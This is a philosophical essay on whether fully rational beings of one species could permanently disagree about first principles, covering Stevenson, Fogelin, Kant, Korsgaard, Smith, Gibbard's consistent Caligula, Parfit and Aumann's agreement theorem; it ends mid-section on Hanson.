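# Can a Species of Rational Beings Disagree Permanently About First Principles?

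## What would count as lasting disagreement about first principles?

The question of whether moral disagreement can be permanent belongs to both ethics, the study of how to live and act, and metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any of them can be true. People who disagree about the death penalty or a new tax often disagree about facts, such as whether executions deter murder, and evidence can then reduce their disagreement. Some philosophers think that evidence and clear thinking would eventually resolve every moral disagreement. The sociologist Max Weber and the philosopher Isaiah Berlin disagreed and, on Knoll's reading in *Deep Disagreements on Values, Justice, and Moral Issues* (2020), held that reason cannot settle conflicts between ultimate human ends.

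Members of one species evolved together, so they have similar bodies and needs, and probably many of the same feelings. This gives them a better chance than members of different species of ending up with the same basic values. They may already tolerate a good deal of variety in their lesser values. The question is whether they could still differ in their basic values, however long and well they reasoned.

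### First principles and lesser values

A first principle is a value or norm that its holder does not derive from any further value or norm. A norm is a standard of behaviour that someone can state and follow, whether or not many people do. Suppose a woman gives money to a hospital because it heals the sick, and she wants the sick healed because she thinks suffering is bad. If she has no further reason for thinking suffering is bad, that is a first principle for her. Her support for the hospital is a derived value, which she would give up if she learned that the hospital was killing its patients.

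Most people probably hold several first principles. Berlin's example is liberty and equality, which can conflict. People who use their liberty usually end up unequal, and keeping them equal usually means curbing somebody's liberty. In his view, such values can clash within one person as easily as between two cultures. So two people might hold the same first principles and still disagree about which should give way.

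A foundational value is a first principle that its holder also uses to judge other values, including other people's. Not every first principle is used this way. For example, someone can love chess without deriving that love from any other value, and still think no worse of a neighbour who finds the game dull. Chess is a nonessential value for her, meaning that she could give it up, or see others lack it, without thinking anyone mistaken or wronged.

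"Nonessential value" has no settled use in philosophy, and this is only a working distinction that leaves some cases hard to classify. An observant Jew who keeps kosher usually sees no fault in a gentile's eating bacon, yet may think it seriously wrong to drop the diet herself, so her value meets only half of the test. A Jain refuses meat on the principle of not harming living things, which applies to a butcher of any religion. A person doesn't expect strangers to love her mother, but she may think very badly of a stranger who abandons his own. For some people, love of wilderness is a taste. Others believe there is something wrong with anyone who could pave the last forest without regret, and a person might move from the first attitude to the second without noticing.

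Another way to draw a line is to ask which values separately arising minds would all arrive at. *LLM alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* is a dialogue, mostly about AI, between tutor vals and davidad (the online name of a research programme director) on the web forum LessWrong. In it, davidad expects such minds to agree on compassion and the relief of suffering, but not on the value of burning incense or building stupas. He also expects them to agree on non-coercion, but not on "one man, one vote", because it can be hard to say what counts as one individual. These conjectures sort values by how widely they would be shared, not by how their holders treat them. A devout person may regard burning incense as essential even if other minds would not value it.

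In an informal online essay, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Andrew Critch (2026) asks what verdict members of very different civilisations would give on a moral question if they were all trying to give the same one. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, or Schelling point, which is the option people pick when they try to match each other's choice without communicating. Two visitors who have agreed to meet in Paris but not where, and who cannot reach each other, will probably both try the Eiffel Tower at noon. A Parisian commenting on the essay would have gone to the square in front of Notre-Dame, so the answer depends on who is choosing. Critch considers only pro tanto judgements, which count for or against an act to some extent without settling whether to do it. Read this way, "lying is bad" gives a reason against telling a lie but does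 not rule it out.

In the same discussion, Critch considers one of several possibilities listed by Wei Dai, another forum writer, that "most intelligent beings end up having shared moral values along with idiosyncratic values". Critch thinks this mixture arises because civilisations do better when their members have some notions of good that the larger group does not dictate. That may be right about the lesser values, but it does not follow that the shared values must include everybody's first principles.

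### Belief, attitude and a quarrel over foreign aid

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson's distinction between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude is the most useful tool for analyzing such disputes. In an example from Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Self Quiz*, two people disagree in belief if one is confident that a certain candidate will become president and the other expects her rival to win. If they agree on who will win, but one is delighted and the other is appalled, they disagree in attitude. A person can also face a moral problem alone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* separates these personal problems, where an individual is uncertain, from interpersonal ones, where people disagree.

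Ethical arguments usually involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. Stevenson held that disagreement in attitude predominates, and Oxford University Press's summary of his essay "The Nature of Ethical Disagreement" gives two reasons. Attitudes determine which beliefs are relevant to the argument, and they determine when it is over. Science can normally settle the disagreement in belief, and this often brings attitudes into agreement too. But two people could agree on every fact and still want opposite things.

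Stevenson's distinction came with a theory, emotivism. As Leslie Allan explains it, emotivism holds that the primary function of ethical words is to express the speaker's attitude and invite the hearer to share it. A moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts, would describe the remaining disagreement as a disagreement in belief about one of those facts. Both can still use the distinction if a fundamental disagreement is defined as a difference in values that would remain if the parties agreed on all *nonmoral* facts and made no errors of reasoning. This definition leaves open whether the remaining difference is a clash of attitudes or of moral beliefs.

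Foreign aid is a good test case. Suppose a government can spend a sum at home, where it would do 1 unit of good, or abroad, where it would do *A* units. Each citizen gives good done abroad some weight *w*, relative to the same good done at home, and favours the aid if *w* × *A* is greater than 1. Ruth supports the aid and Omar opposes it. Their disagreement could take at least three forms.

In one version, they both set *w* at 0.5. Ruth believes that *A* is 10, which gives 5, so she supports the aid. Omar believes that *A* is only 1 because officials will steal most of the money. That gives 0.5, so he opposes the aid. Their dispute looks moral but is about a fact, and a good audit could end it.

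Now suppose they agree that *A* is 10. Ruth still sets *w* at 0.5, but Omar sets it at 0.05, so he again arrives at 0.5. An audit will not settle this disagreement. Both accept that the good of foreigners counts and that the good of compatriots counts for more, but they differ over how much more. Omar would change sides if *A* rose above 20. Weber thought that science could not answer questions of this sort, such as how far an end justifies the means or how much weight to give unwanted side effects.

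In the last version, Omar sets *w* at zero. He says a government holds taxes in trust for its own citizens, and benefits to anyone else give it no reason to spend, so no value of *A* will change his mind. If he would say the same if he knew all the nonmoral facts and made no mistakes in his reasoning, he and Ruth have a fundamental disagreement.

The size of a disagreement is a poor guide to whether it is fundamental. Omar's zero may rest on a belief that governments which spend abroad soon neglect their own poor, in which case it is a derived value, open to evidence like any other. The dispute over weights can also be fundamental, if neither person derives their number from anything further.

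Omar also can't simply tell Ruth which version they are in. Suppose he complains about theft, an audit finds none, and he still opposes the aid, now saying that it breeds dependence. He may have had both reasons all along. Or his complaint about theft may have been confabulation, which means sincerely explaining one's act or judgement by a reason that did not produce it. Ruth could be wrong about her own reasons in the same way.

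An apparent disagreement about first principles may also be a misunderstanding. *Three Worlds Collide*, a 2009 novella by Eliezer Yudkowsky, imagines humans meeting one alien species that regards eating its own young as a sacred duty and another that finds all suffering abhorrent, including that of humans. A later LessWrong post, *Three Worlds Collide assumes calibration is solved*, objects that nobody in the story checks whether the three species understand one another. The post proposes a test in which each side restates the other's position and the other side grades the result. One reader replied that this was like answering the trolley problem by asking whether the trolley has brakes. That is a fair defense of the story, since an author can stipulate any conflict in fiction. But real disputants may have misunderstood each other, so the test seems worth running before concluding that they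 disagree about first principles.

### Deep disagreement

Fundamental disagreement is easy to confuse with what the philosopher Robert Fogelin, in a 1985 paper, called deep disagreement. Fogelin asked what argument can achieve between people as they are. Barris (2018) lays out Fogelin's reasoning in *Deep Disagreement and the Virtues of Argumentative and Epistemic Incapacity*. An argument needs a background of beliefs and preferences that both parties share. So many other beliefs depend on some of those in the background that a person cannot doubt them without upsetting most of the rest. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared them to the hinges on which a door turns, and Fogelin also called them framework propositions. When two people have different hinges, each can give reasons, but those reasons do not persuade the other.

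Fogelin's example was abortion. The parties may agree about the biology and the sanctity of human life, but only one of them believes that an immortal soul enters the fertilised egg at or near conception. That belief belongs to a religious tradition, with its own revelation and habits of thought, so no one can test it separately.

But whether there are souls is not a moral question. If both parties came to know the answer, their quarrel about abortion might end, in which case it was deep but not fundamental. A disagreement can also be fundamental without any great clash of frameworks. Ruth and Omar might have the same religion and schooling, trust the same statistics, argue without difficulty, and discover at the end that she counts foreigners' interests and he does not. Knoll would probably still call their disagreement deep, since he uses the word for any good-faith disagreement that reasons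 and arguments cannot resolve, and does not commit himself to Fogelin's explanation.

Harvey Siegel objects to Fogelin that people do debate framework propositions, in philosophy courses for instance, and sees no reason why they should not. Barris answers that these people only appear to be debating, because a framework proposition gets its force in argument from the framework around it, and anyone who judges it from outside that framework begs the question. This answer looks too strong, because Fogelin himself allowed that forms of life overlap and crisscross. Where they overlap, the parties share something to argue from, though whether it is enough varies from case to case.

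Barris goes further than Fogelin and holds that each side's statements are strictly unintelligible to the other. He concedes that Fogelin would probably reject this. If Barris were right, fundamental disagreement would be harder to establish, because two people who cannot understand each other have no basis for reporting that their values conflict.

The philosopher Richard Feldman notes that a disagreement can also end rationally with both sides suspending judgement. That is some help in a dispute about souls, but less in one about an aid budget, because the government will either spend the money or not.

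### Reasoning well

"Rational" has a weaker and a stronger sense. Procedural rationality requires consistency, sound inference and fitting means to ends, but it doesn't restrict which ends one has. Substantive rationality also requires responsiveness to reasons that hold whatever one's ends are. Omar, with his weight of zero, is procedurally rational if his beliefs are consistent and he votes as they imply, and in the weaker sense that settles whether he is rational. A defender of the stronger sense may answer that a starving child gives anyone a reason to help, whether or not they care, and that missing this reason is as much a mistake as adding up a column wrongly.

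The choice between senses of "rational" can settle the question in advance. If reasons of that kind exist and support only one set of first principles, then fully rational beings agree on those principles more or less by definition. Whether such reasons exist is a question for the arguments that reason compels agreement. The procedural sense leaves more to find out and is the natural place to start.

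### Four questions in one

Asking whether rational beings of one species can disagree permanently about first principles could mean asking whether such beings are conceivable, that is, whether anyone can describe them without contradiction. Yudkowsky's novella seems to describe something close, although each of its species is more or less of one mind and the conflict is between species. A story is weak evidence in any case, because people can seem to conceive of something impossible, such as a largest prime number, until they see the proof that there is none.

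The question could instead be whether the disagreement would survive ideal reflection, the imagined process of thinking with full information, no errors and unlimited time. Nobody can carry out this process to check. Philosophers call the coming together of different parties' values convergence. Values can converge under ideal reflection or in actual history, and one does not guarantee the other. davidad thinks that human values depend on the path people took to them, but that the paths would still meet on reflection. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* leaves open anything from complete convergence to none, and treats the values people might hold as a spectrum from the wholly personal to the universally shared. Partial convergence is therefore possible. For example, a species might come to agree on nine principles and stay divided on a tenth.

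A biologist would more naturally ask whether evolution could produce such a species, and whether several sets of basic values would persist in one population under selection or all but one would be eliminated. A historian or political theorist would ask whether a society could live with the division. For them, "permanently" would mean something like "for as long as the society lasts".

The answers may well differ. A religious division could last a thousand years in a society even though full information would quickly end it. Another division might survive any amount of reflection, yet break its society apart within a generation. Evolution might never have produced the second kind, even though it is easy to imagine.

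## Must fully rational beings agree on first principles?

Several philosophers have argued that disagreement about first principles could not persist after ideal reflection. Immanuel Kant based his argument on what it is to have a will, Christine Korsgaard on what it is to value anything, and Michael Smith on what it is to have a reason. Derek Parfit instead predicted that people in ideal conditions would come to hold similar moral beliefs. Critics often respond by imagining an emperor who loves torture and makes no mistakes in his reasoning.

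### Kant's law for every rational being

Kant noticed that moral requirements don't seem to depend on what anyone wants. "Save money if you want a comfortable old age" applies only to people who want one, whereas "don't make promises you mean to break" applies to people whatever they care about. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that if the moral law came from human wants or feelings, it would bind only beings who had them. Because he held that it binds without exception, he concluded that it must come from reason and bind every rational being, human or not. He thought it held even for God, though a perfectly good will would follow it without feeling it as a command.

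Kant thought that if a moral law can't draw on any particular wants, only the form of a law remains, which is that it holds for everybody. The law therefore requires rational beings to act only on principles that they could will everyone to act on. One of his examples is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everybody in need did this, nobody would believe such promises and he would get no loan, so he cannot consistently will both his plan and a world in which everyone follows it. Kant also explained why anyone should obey the law. According to Wood (1999) in *Autonomy as the Ground of Morality*, Kant's answer is that the law binds a person only because it comes from that person's own will.

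David Hume had already denied, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that reason could do this. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp 2001) quotes his claim that a desire lacks "any representative quality". Because a desire, unlike a belief, doesn't represent the world, it can't be false, and reason can't show it to be mistaken. A thirsty man can learn through reason that the well is dry, but not that he is wrong to be thirsty. Hume concluded that reason is the slave of the passions, and that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger.

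Korsgaard and other Kantians reply to Hume that if reason has no authority over what people do, it can't even require them to take the means to their ends. Suppose a woman wants to be rid of her toothache, knows that a dentist would cure it, has nothing against going, and still doesn't go. Most people would call her irrational, so she seems bound by at least one norm that doesn't come from a desire. This is a good reply to Hume, but it falls far short of establishing a law against lying promises. Even a torturer can be good at fitting means to ends, which is part of procedural rationality.

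The move from the form of a law to its content is also doubtful. Kant thought nobody could will a world in which people never help one another, because anyone might need help. Henry Sidgwick objected that a strong and independent man might prefer to go without help rather than owe anything to others. Korsgaard herself concedes that although a free will must act on some law, this doesn't settle whose interests the law covers. An egoist, for example, acts on a law that considers only his own interests.

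### From valuing anything to valuing everyone

Korsgaard tries to close this gap. Her lectures *The Sources of Normativity* ask what gives moral concepts the right to give laws to us, a question that she thinks becomes urgent when morality demands something hard. Her argument begins from much less than morality and runs roughly as follows:

1. A reflective being can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it. To act, it needs a reason.
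2. It finds reasons in descriptions under which it values itself, such as mother, teacher or citizen. Korsgaard calls these practical identities.
3. It could give up any one of these, but if it gave up all of them it would have no reason to do anything.
4. It needs practical identities because it is a reflective being. So when it takes reasons from any of them, it treats its own rational nature as valuable.
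5. Reasons are not private. A being that treats its own rational nature as a source of reasons must treat everyone else's the same way.

If this argument works, anyone who values anything, even chess, must on reflection value every rational being. Walden describes the dispute that followed as one between Kantian and Humean constructivists. Both think valuers construct values rather than discover them. Korsgaard, the Kantian, thinks certain duties follow from every practical point of view. The American philosopher Sharon Street, the Humean, thinks almost nothing follows from the mere fact of valuing something, and that people's reasons depend on the particular values they happen to start with.

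One weak point is the move from needing something to valuing it. A doctor's work exists only because people fall ill, but she can love the work without valuing illness. Korsgaard would answer that rational nature is more than a background condition, because things have no value until someone's choice gives them value, and a chooser who had no value could not give any. But someone who thinks that music or the absence of pain is good in itself will reject this, as will someone who thinks that caring about a thing doesn't require a further source of value.

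The last step is even harder to defend. Korsgaard asks her reader to imagine being tormented by a stranger and asking him how he would like it if someone did that to him. She argues that the stranger can't carry on as before, because he now hears the objection as a reason, just as he can't hear a language he knows as mere noise. He probably does understand the objection, but that needn't give him a reason to stop. A chess player understands why her opponent wants to save his queen, and this gives her no reason to help him.

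Another objection, from David Enoch, is that even if certain values are part of being an agent, someone could ask why they should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", a being that does much the same things without those values. Korsgaard's defenders answer that nobody can step outside agency to ask the question. They may be right, but this reply helps Korsgaard only if concern for others is part of agency, and the example of the chess player makes that doubtful.

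### Smith on what rational people would want

*Converging on values* (Hubin 1999) describes the puzzle that Smith addresses in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Moral statements seem to be objective and also to motivate people, but on the usual theory motivation comes from desires, which are subjective. Smith appeals instead to the desires people would have if they were fully rational. On his account, a person has a normative reason to do something (a consideration that counts in favour of it whether or not it moves her) if her fully rational self would want her to do it in her actual circumstances. He adds that the fully rational selves of different people must all want the same thing for anyone in those circumstances. Without this convergence, he thinks, there are no normative reasons.

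The English philosopher Bernard Williams had started from nearly the same place but drawn a different conclusion. He held that people have a reason to act only if sound deliberation could lead them to the act from something they already care about, and he called such reasons internal. In his example, a man who wants a gin and tonic is about to mix one from a bottle of petrol that he thinks is gin. He has no reason to drink it, because he would lose interest if he knew what it was. People can therefore be mistaken about what they have reason to do. But if a man treats his wife badly, and nothing he cares about would make him stop however well he thought it over, Williams says he has no reason to stop, though other people can still call him cruel and try to prevent him.

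In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) points out that Smith and Williams largely agree about what full rationality is. For both, a fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes using her imagination. Smith adds that she must not suffer from depression or similar states, and must want her desires as a whole to be coherent and justified. Neither requires her to end up wanting anything in particular. Smith's claim that fully rational agents would converge in their desires is interesting because he doesn't guarantee it by defining rational people as those who want the right things.

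Tastes seem to refute Smith's claim that the desires of fully rational agents would converge, since nobody expects rational reflection to make everyone prefer beer to wine. Smith replies that such a preference is part of a person's circumstances. Beer drinkers and wine drinkers can agree that anybody who prefers wine has a reason to go to the good wine bar. Sobel finds this reply clever but thinks it works only for preferences that people treat as tastes. He borrows a distinction from Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it. That dislike is a taste. Gibbard's opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel even if he should someday want to be. So for desires to converge as Smith needs, all fully rational agents would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and also share the same ideals.

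Smith's full convergence would require a great deal of agreement. Sobel mentions people who want to dress fashionably even in a future where they have stopped caring about fashion, and who don't think others immoral or irrational for lacking this ideal. A Jew who keeps kosher and sees nothing wrong with a gentile eating bacon is in a similar position. Reflection would have to either remove these personal ideals or give them to everybody, which is much harder to believe than that it would turn everyone against torture.

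Smith gives two arguments that reasons require convergence among rational agents. The first is that without convergence, people who argue about reasons would be talking past each other, because each would be talking about reasons relative to himself. Sobel answers that two people can argue about what a third has reason to do, and on Williams's theory there is a fact about her that makes one of them right. Smith's second argument is that without convergence, people's reasons would depend on the desires they happened to start with, which is arbitrary. Sobel replies that liking chocolate ice cream better than vanilla gives him a reason to choose it, even though he could be fully rational without liking it. He also can't take seriously the idea that people would have no reason to avoid pain merely because rational agents had failed to converge.

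Smith's evidence that rational beings would converge is historical. He notes that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has helped to end some entrenched disputes, and he thinks the best explanation is that people are converging on moral truths. Sobel doubts that good reasoning was the main cause, because many of the winning arguments contained errors or relied on religious authority. Often the people who might have objected were in no position to do so, or everyone involved had the same moral education and vocabulary. Smith needs cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic, and Sobel says Smith hasn't supplied them. Agreement among living humans would not be enough either, because if it were, people could make themselves right by killing the dissenters.

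Members of one species need to agree only with each other, not with every possible rational being, and their common starting point might be enough for that. But then evolution or upbringing would explain most of the agreement, and reasoning would merely have revealed it.

Smith later tried another argument. In papers from the 2010s, he argued that an agent has to rely on its later self not to interfere with its thinking and acting, and that an ideal agent would also avoid interfering with every other agent and give them some help. In a lecture, Smith (2018) said that two of the many normative standpoints are thoroughly global and free of anyone's idiosyncrasies. The move from one's later self to everyone else looks much like Korsgaard's last step, and someone who cares only about himself could refuse either step.

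### A consistent Caligula

Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, a discussion of Korsgaard's lectures, introduced a hypothetical version of Caligula, the Roman emperor with a reputation for cruelty. As Hopster (2017) describes the case in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, this Caligula judges that he has reason to torture people for fun. He is ideally coherent and imaginative, knows all the relevant facts, and still approves of torture after reflecting on it. Street calls such figures ideally coherent eccentrics.

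We can suppose that Caligula knows how nerves work and that his victims feel pain as sharply as he does. He clearly remembers being in agony himself. He knows that his victims have harmed nobody, and he knows what in his childhood made him this way. Above all, he wants to torture people. He wants health, money and loyal guards because they let him keep doing it, and he doesn't want anyone to torture him.

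Anyone looking for a mistake in Caligula's thinking would probably start with his beliefs. Real torturers often tell themselves that their victims are guilty or hardly feel the pain, but Caligula believes neither. He also pursues his ends effectively, since he pays his guards on time and looks after his health.

Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, sets a stricter test. Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, explains that if people's choices meet certain consistency conditions, they choose as if they had put a number on every outcome, multiplied it by the outcome's probability, and picked the option with the highest total. Many ordinary people fail this test. In an example by Richard Zeckhauser, a person must play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver and can pay to have one bullet removed. Most people would pay more to remove the only bullet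 than to remove one of four. But removing one of four bullets raises the chance of survival from 1/3 to 1/2, and so does paying in a two-round game where the player first faces three bullets and, if he survives, faces two more that he can pay to remove. He survives both rounds with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 if he doesn't pay, and 1/2 if he does. Removing two bullets to empty the gun is surely worth more than removing one, so he should pay more in the four-bullet game than in the one-bullet game. Gibbard accepts this argument but notes that experts dispute the conditions behind it.

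Caligula can satisfy expected utility theory, which requires him to have some scale of value but not any particular one. If he gives each hour of torturing someone a value of 1 and everything else a value of 0, he will choose an even chance of 30 hours or none over a certain 10 hours, because the gamble has an expected value of 0.5 × 30 = 15.

Another test is to ask what Caligula would say in his victim's place. Gibbard treats a judgement about what one ought to do as something like a plan, which can be for a situation one will never be in, such as being Brutus on the Ides of March. Plans are inconsistent when no complete plan for living could contain them all. Caligula plans to torture if he is the emperor, and to resist and escape if he is the victim. Both fit into one complete plan, just as a chess player can plan to attack the black king when she has White and the white king when she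 has Black.

Caligula might still dislike being the kind of person he is. But suppose he would refuse a pill that would make him kind, because a kind Caligula would torture nobody. Cruelty is then an ideal for him in Gibbard's sense, just as opposition to cruelty is for Gibbard. Smith's demand for a coherent and justified set of desires doesn't show that Caligula is irrational either. His desires are probably more unified than most people's. He can't justify his love of torture by anything further, but someone who thinks suffering is bad in itself can't justify that view by anything further either.

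So the case seems free of contradiction, and it puts pressure on everyone. The following claims cannot all be true:

- Caligula makes no error of fact, logic or coherence, and he sees no reason to stop.
- Someone who makes no error of these kinds sees every reason that he has.
- Caligula has a reason to stop.

Kant and Korsgaard must say that Caligula makes some error. So must Smith, as long as he expects convergence. If convergence fails, Smith must deny that Caligula has any reasons at all. Williams and Street can accept that Caligula makes no error, but they must deny that he has a reason to stop. Parfit would say that someone can avoid all such errors and still fail to see a reason. Gibbard also thinks Caligula can be coherent and wrong, but he doesn't appeal to independent moral truths as Parfit does. When Gibbard says that Caligula ought to stop, he is roughly planning not to torture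 anyone if he is ever in Caligula's place, and Caligula's consistency gives him no cause to change that plan.

Korsgaard's position is convincing only if she can find Caligula's error without assuming that cruelty is an error. If the only evidence that he is irrational is that he enjoys torture, then "rational" partly means "not cruel". Rational beings would then agree about cruelty by definition, and Caligula could reply that he does not care about being rational in that sense.

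Street's theory also faces an objection. It allows people to make mistakes about their reasons. In Hopster's example, Laura orders bluefin tuna, forgetting that the species is endangered and that she objects to eating endangered species, so she is wrong by her own standards. Caligula is not wrong by his own standards when he tortures people. Hopster reports Michael Bratman's objection that people ordinarily think Caligula has no reason to torture, however wholeheartedly he approves of it. According to a commenter on the philosophy blog exapologist (2013), Street seems to reply by separating moral reasons from a person's reasons overall. Caligula may then be acting immorally, and other people may have every reason to stop him, even though he has no reason overall to stop himself.

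Hopster answers that people are less committed to universal moral truth than philosophers assume. He cites experiments that asked people whether at least one side in a disagreement must be mistaken. In a study by Wright and colleagues, 60% to 85% treated the acceptability of robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as an objective matter, but only 15% did so for abortion in the first trimester. Sarkissian and colleagues found that people became more relativist as the person judging came from a more alien way of life, up to beings from outer space. These findings may help Street if Caligula is an alien, but they help less if he is someone from our own society. Surveys also can't show whether he is making a mistake, only whether people think he is.

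Hopster also suggests that the most bizarre coherent agents should not count as moral agents. This has the same fault as calling Caligula irrational for being cruel, because it produces agreement by excluding the person who disagrees.

### Parfit's prediction and future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit wrote that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage and that nobody could yet predict whether it would reach agreement as mathematics does. He was more hopeful in *On What Matters* (2011), where he predicted that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they all knew the relevant nonmoral facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He needed something like this to be true because he thought that if many clear-headed people would still disagree with him in ideal conditions, he could hardly believe that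 he was the one able to see moral truths.

Some of the agreement Parfit hoped for would be surprising. According to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, he considered it an objective truth that nobody could ever deserve to suffer. Kant thought criminals deserve punishment, so two of the best-known defenders of agreement disagreed about what looks like a first principle.

Parfit's prediction is about beliefs, whereas Smith's is about desires. Caligula could come to believe that suffering is bad and torture people anyway. In Stevenson's terms, he would then disagree with us in attitude but not in belief. If he does not come to believe it, Parfit has to say that something is distorting Caligula's judgement. That is plausible if Caligula is drunk or frightened. But if his love of cruelty itself counts as the distortion, no disagreement could refute the prediction.

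To show that a desire can be irrational without being inconsistent, Parfit invented a man who cares in the ordinary way about all his future pleasures and pains except those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. Most people find this crazy, though the man has no false beliefs and his choices may all be consistent.

Street's "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), which sets out her case for eccentrics, defends a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, summarises her two readings of the story. In the first, the man's indifference ends at midnight and he spends Tuesday regretting his choice. He is in conflict with himself, almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. In the second, he is indifferent on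 Tuesdays too. Street calls this man Indy and imagines that on Tuesdays he becomes detached from pain, as a Buddhist monk might on hot coals. Once she has described him fully, Indy seems odd but not obviously irrational, because he doesn't suffer on Tuesdays in the normal way.

The blogger objects that Indy's preference then depends on how the pain feels, not on what day it is. He proposes a cleaner test, in which Indy must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday from a machine that also makes him believe it is Wednesday, so his detachment never begins. If Indy picks Wednesday, he cares about Tuesday suffering, and if he picks Tuesday, he looks as irrational as Parfit said.

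This seems right about Indy, but Street could accept that he picks Tuesday and say that he is consistent and merely very strange. The blogger has shown that Indy still seems irrational when his case is described carefully, and Parfit would say that people recognise reasons through such intuitions. A person can trust that intuition and still be unsure whether Caligula is irrational. Ignoring Tuesdays seems wrong because it is arbitrary, since pain hurts just as much on a Tuesday. Caligula's aim contains no such exception. He does treat his own pain differently from other people's, but nearly everybody does that to some degree.

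Street also used the eccentrics to argue against belief in moral truths that don't depend on people's attitudes. *Moral lottery* (2011), a later post on the same blog, quotes her argument. Many sets of values are coherent, including Caligula's and that of someone devoted to counting blades of grass. If only one set matches the independent truth, people who think theirs does are like someone who assumes he holds the winning ticket in a huge lottery. They are probably as hopeless at recognising the truth as Caligula is. The blogger answers that a lottery player should give each ticket equal odds because he knows how the draw works, but nobody has a similar reason to give "torture is good" and "torture is bad" equal odds. (Street's related 2006 argument from evolution is about how people came by their values.)

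That is a fair answer, and it lets Parfit keep trusting his own judgement that suffering is bad. Gibbard argues that everyone must trust some of their own judgements in this way, because plans ultimately rest on considerations that people weigh without any further reason, and people couldn't plan coherently without some trust in them. But Caligula plans too, and he can give the same answer about his own starting points. Neither Parfit nor Caligula would then have an argument that the other had to accept.

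Even if Parfit's arguments succeeded completely, some disputes might remain. Parfit (2017) says he goes further than most philosophers in claiming that truths about relative value are often indeterminate or imprecise. The weight of a foreigner's good against a compatriot's may be one of these. If every weight from 0.05 to 0.5 were acceptable, Ruth at 0.5 and Omar at 0.05 could both know every moral truth and be making no mistake, yet they would still vote on opposite sides of the aid budget.

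## Does learning where one's values came from bring agreement?

Ruth's weight of 0.5 and Omar's of 0.05 came from their genes, parents and schools rather than from choice. With a different upbringing, each might have had the other's number. One might expect people who learn this about themselves to become less sure of their values and move closer together. Under strict conditions, something like this happens with beliefs about facts.

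### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who follow the rules of probability must give an event the same probability if two conditions hold. First, they have a common prior, meaning that they would give every event the same probability if they had the same information. Second, their current probabilities for that event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

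Suppose an urn holds red and blue balls, and it is equally likely that two-thirds or one-third of them are red. Ruth draws a red ball and puts it back. A red ball is twice as likely to come from a mostly red urn, so she now thinks it 2/3 likely that the urn is mostly red. Omar then draws a blue ball and thinks it 1/3 likely. When they tell each other their numbers, each can work out what the other drew. One red ball and one blue ball cancel out, so both go to 1/2. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), explain that someone's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

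The proof starts from everything that is common knowledge between Omar and Ruth. Omar's private evidence could still be any of several things, but each would have led him to the same probability for the event, or his probability would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event given only the common knowledge is an average of these identical numbers, so it equals Omar's probability. The same is true for Ruth. With a common prior, there is only one probability given the common knowledge, so theirs must match.

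Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. In a case adapted from Aumann's paper, someone draws one of four cards at random, and Ruth and Omar estimate the chance that it is card 1 or card 4. The card drawn is card 1. Ruth learns whether the card is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4, so her estimate is 1/2. Omar learns only whether it is card 4, so his estimate is 1/3. Each knows what kind of hint the other got and can work out the other's estimate, but they still differ. Omar can't be sure that Ruth knows his estimate, because he can't rule out card 3, and if it were card 3, she would not know whether his estimate was 1/3 or 1.

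If they announce their probabilities, they soon agree. When Omar announces 1/3, it becomes common knowledge that the card is not 4. Ruth then announces that she is still at 1/2. If the card were 3, she would have dropped to 0, so Omar now knows that the card is 1 or 2, and he moves to 1/2 as well. Aumann's result implies that such exchanges continue until the probabilities are equal.

If we return to the urn and change only the priors, Ruth starts out 0.9 sure that it is mostly red, and Omar starts at 0.1. Drawing a red ball raises her to about 0.95, and drawing a blue one lowers him to about 0.05. When they tell each other what they drew, the two balls cancel out, and they are back at 0.9 and 0.1. Neither has broken any rule of probability, and neither has any evidence that the other lacks. More evidence would bring them closer, though. If they went on to see ten more red balls than blue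 ones, Ruth would be at 0.9999 and Omar at about 0.99.

Finally, suppose they both think the probability that the urn is mostly red is 1/2 and have no information left to exchange, but they have different goals. They control some public money that would do 1 unit of good at home. They could instead buy a ticket that does 10 units of good abroad if the urn is mostly red and none if it isn't, which is 5 units on average. Ruth counts good done abroad at half its value, so the ticket is worth 2.5 units to her and she wants to buy it. Omar counts good done abroad at 0.05 of its value, so the ticket is worth 0.25 units to him and he wants to keep the money.

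So the theorem applies to a dispute about values only as far as the dispute depends on beliefs. It could help end a quarrel over whether officials steal the aid. A moral realist might try to extend it by treating "foreigners count for half" as a true or false claim that Ruth and Omar can each assign a probability. If they had a common prior over such claims, they could not knowingly disagree about them. But people who differ over first principles probably don't have a common prior over moral claims, and they have nothing like draws from an urn that both would accept as evidence.

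### Hanson on the origins of priors

The economist John Harsanyi held that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann thought his theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other do disagree strongly. He did not think this settled the matter, since such people may suspect each other of systematic bias.

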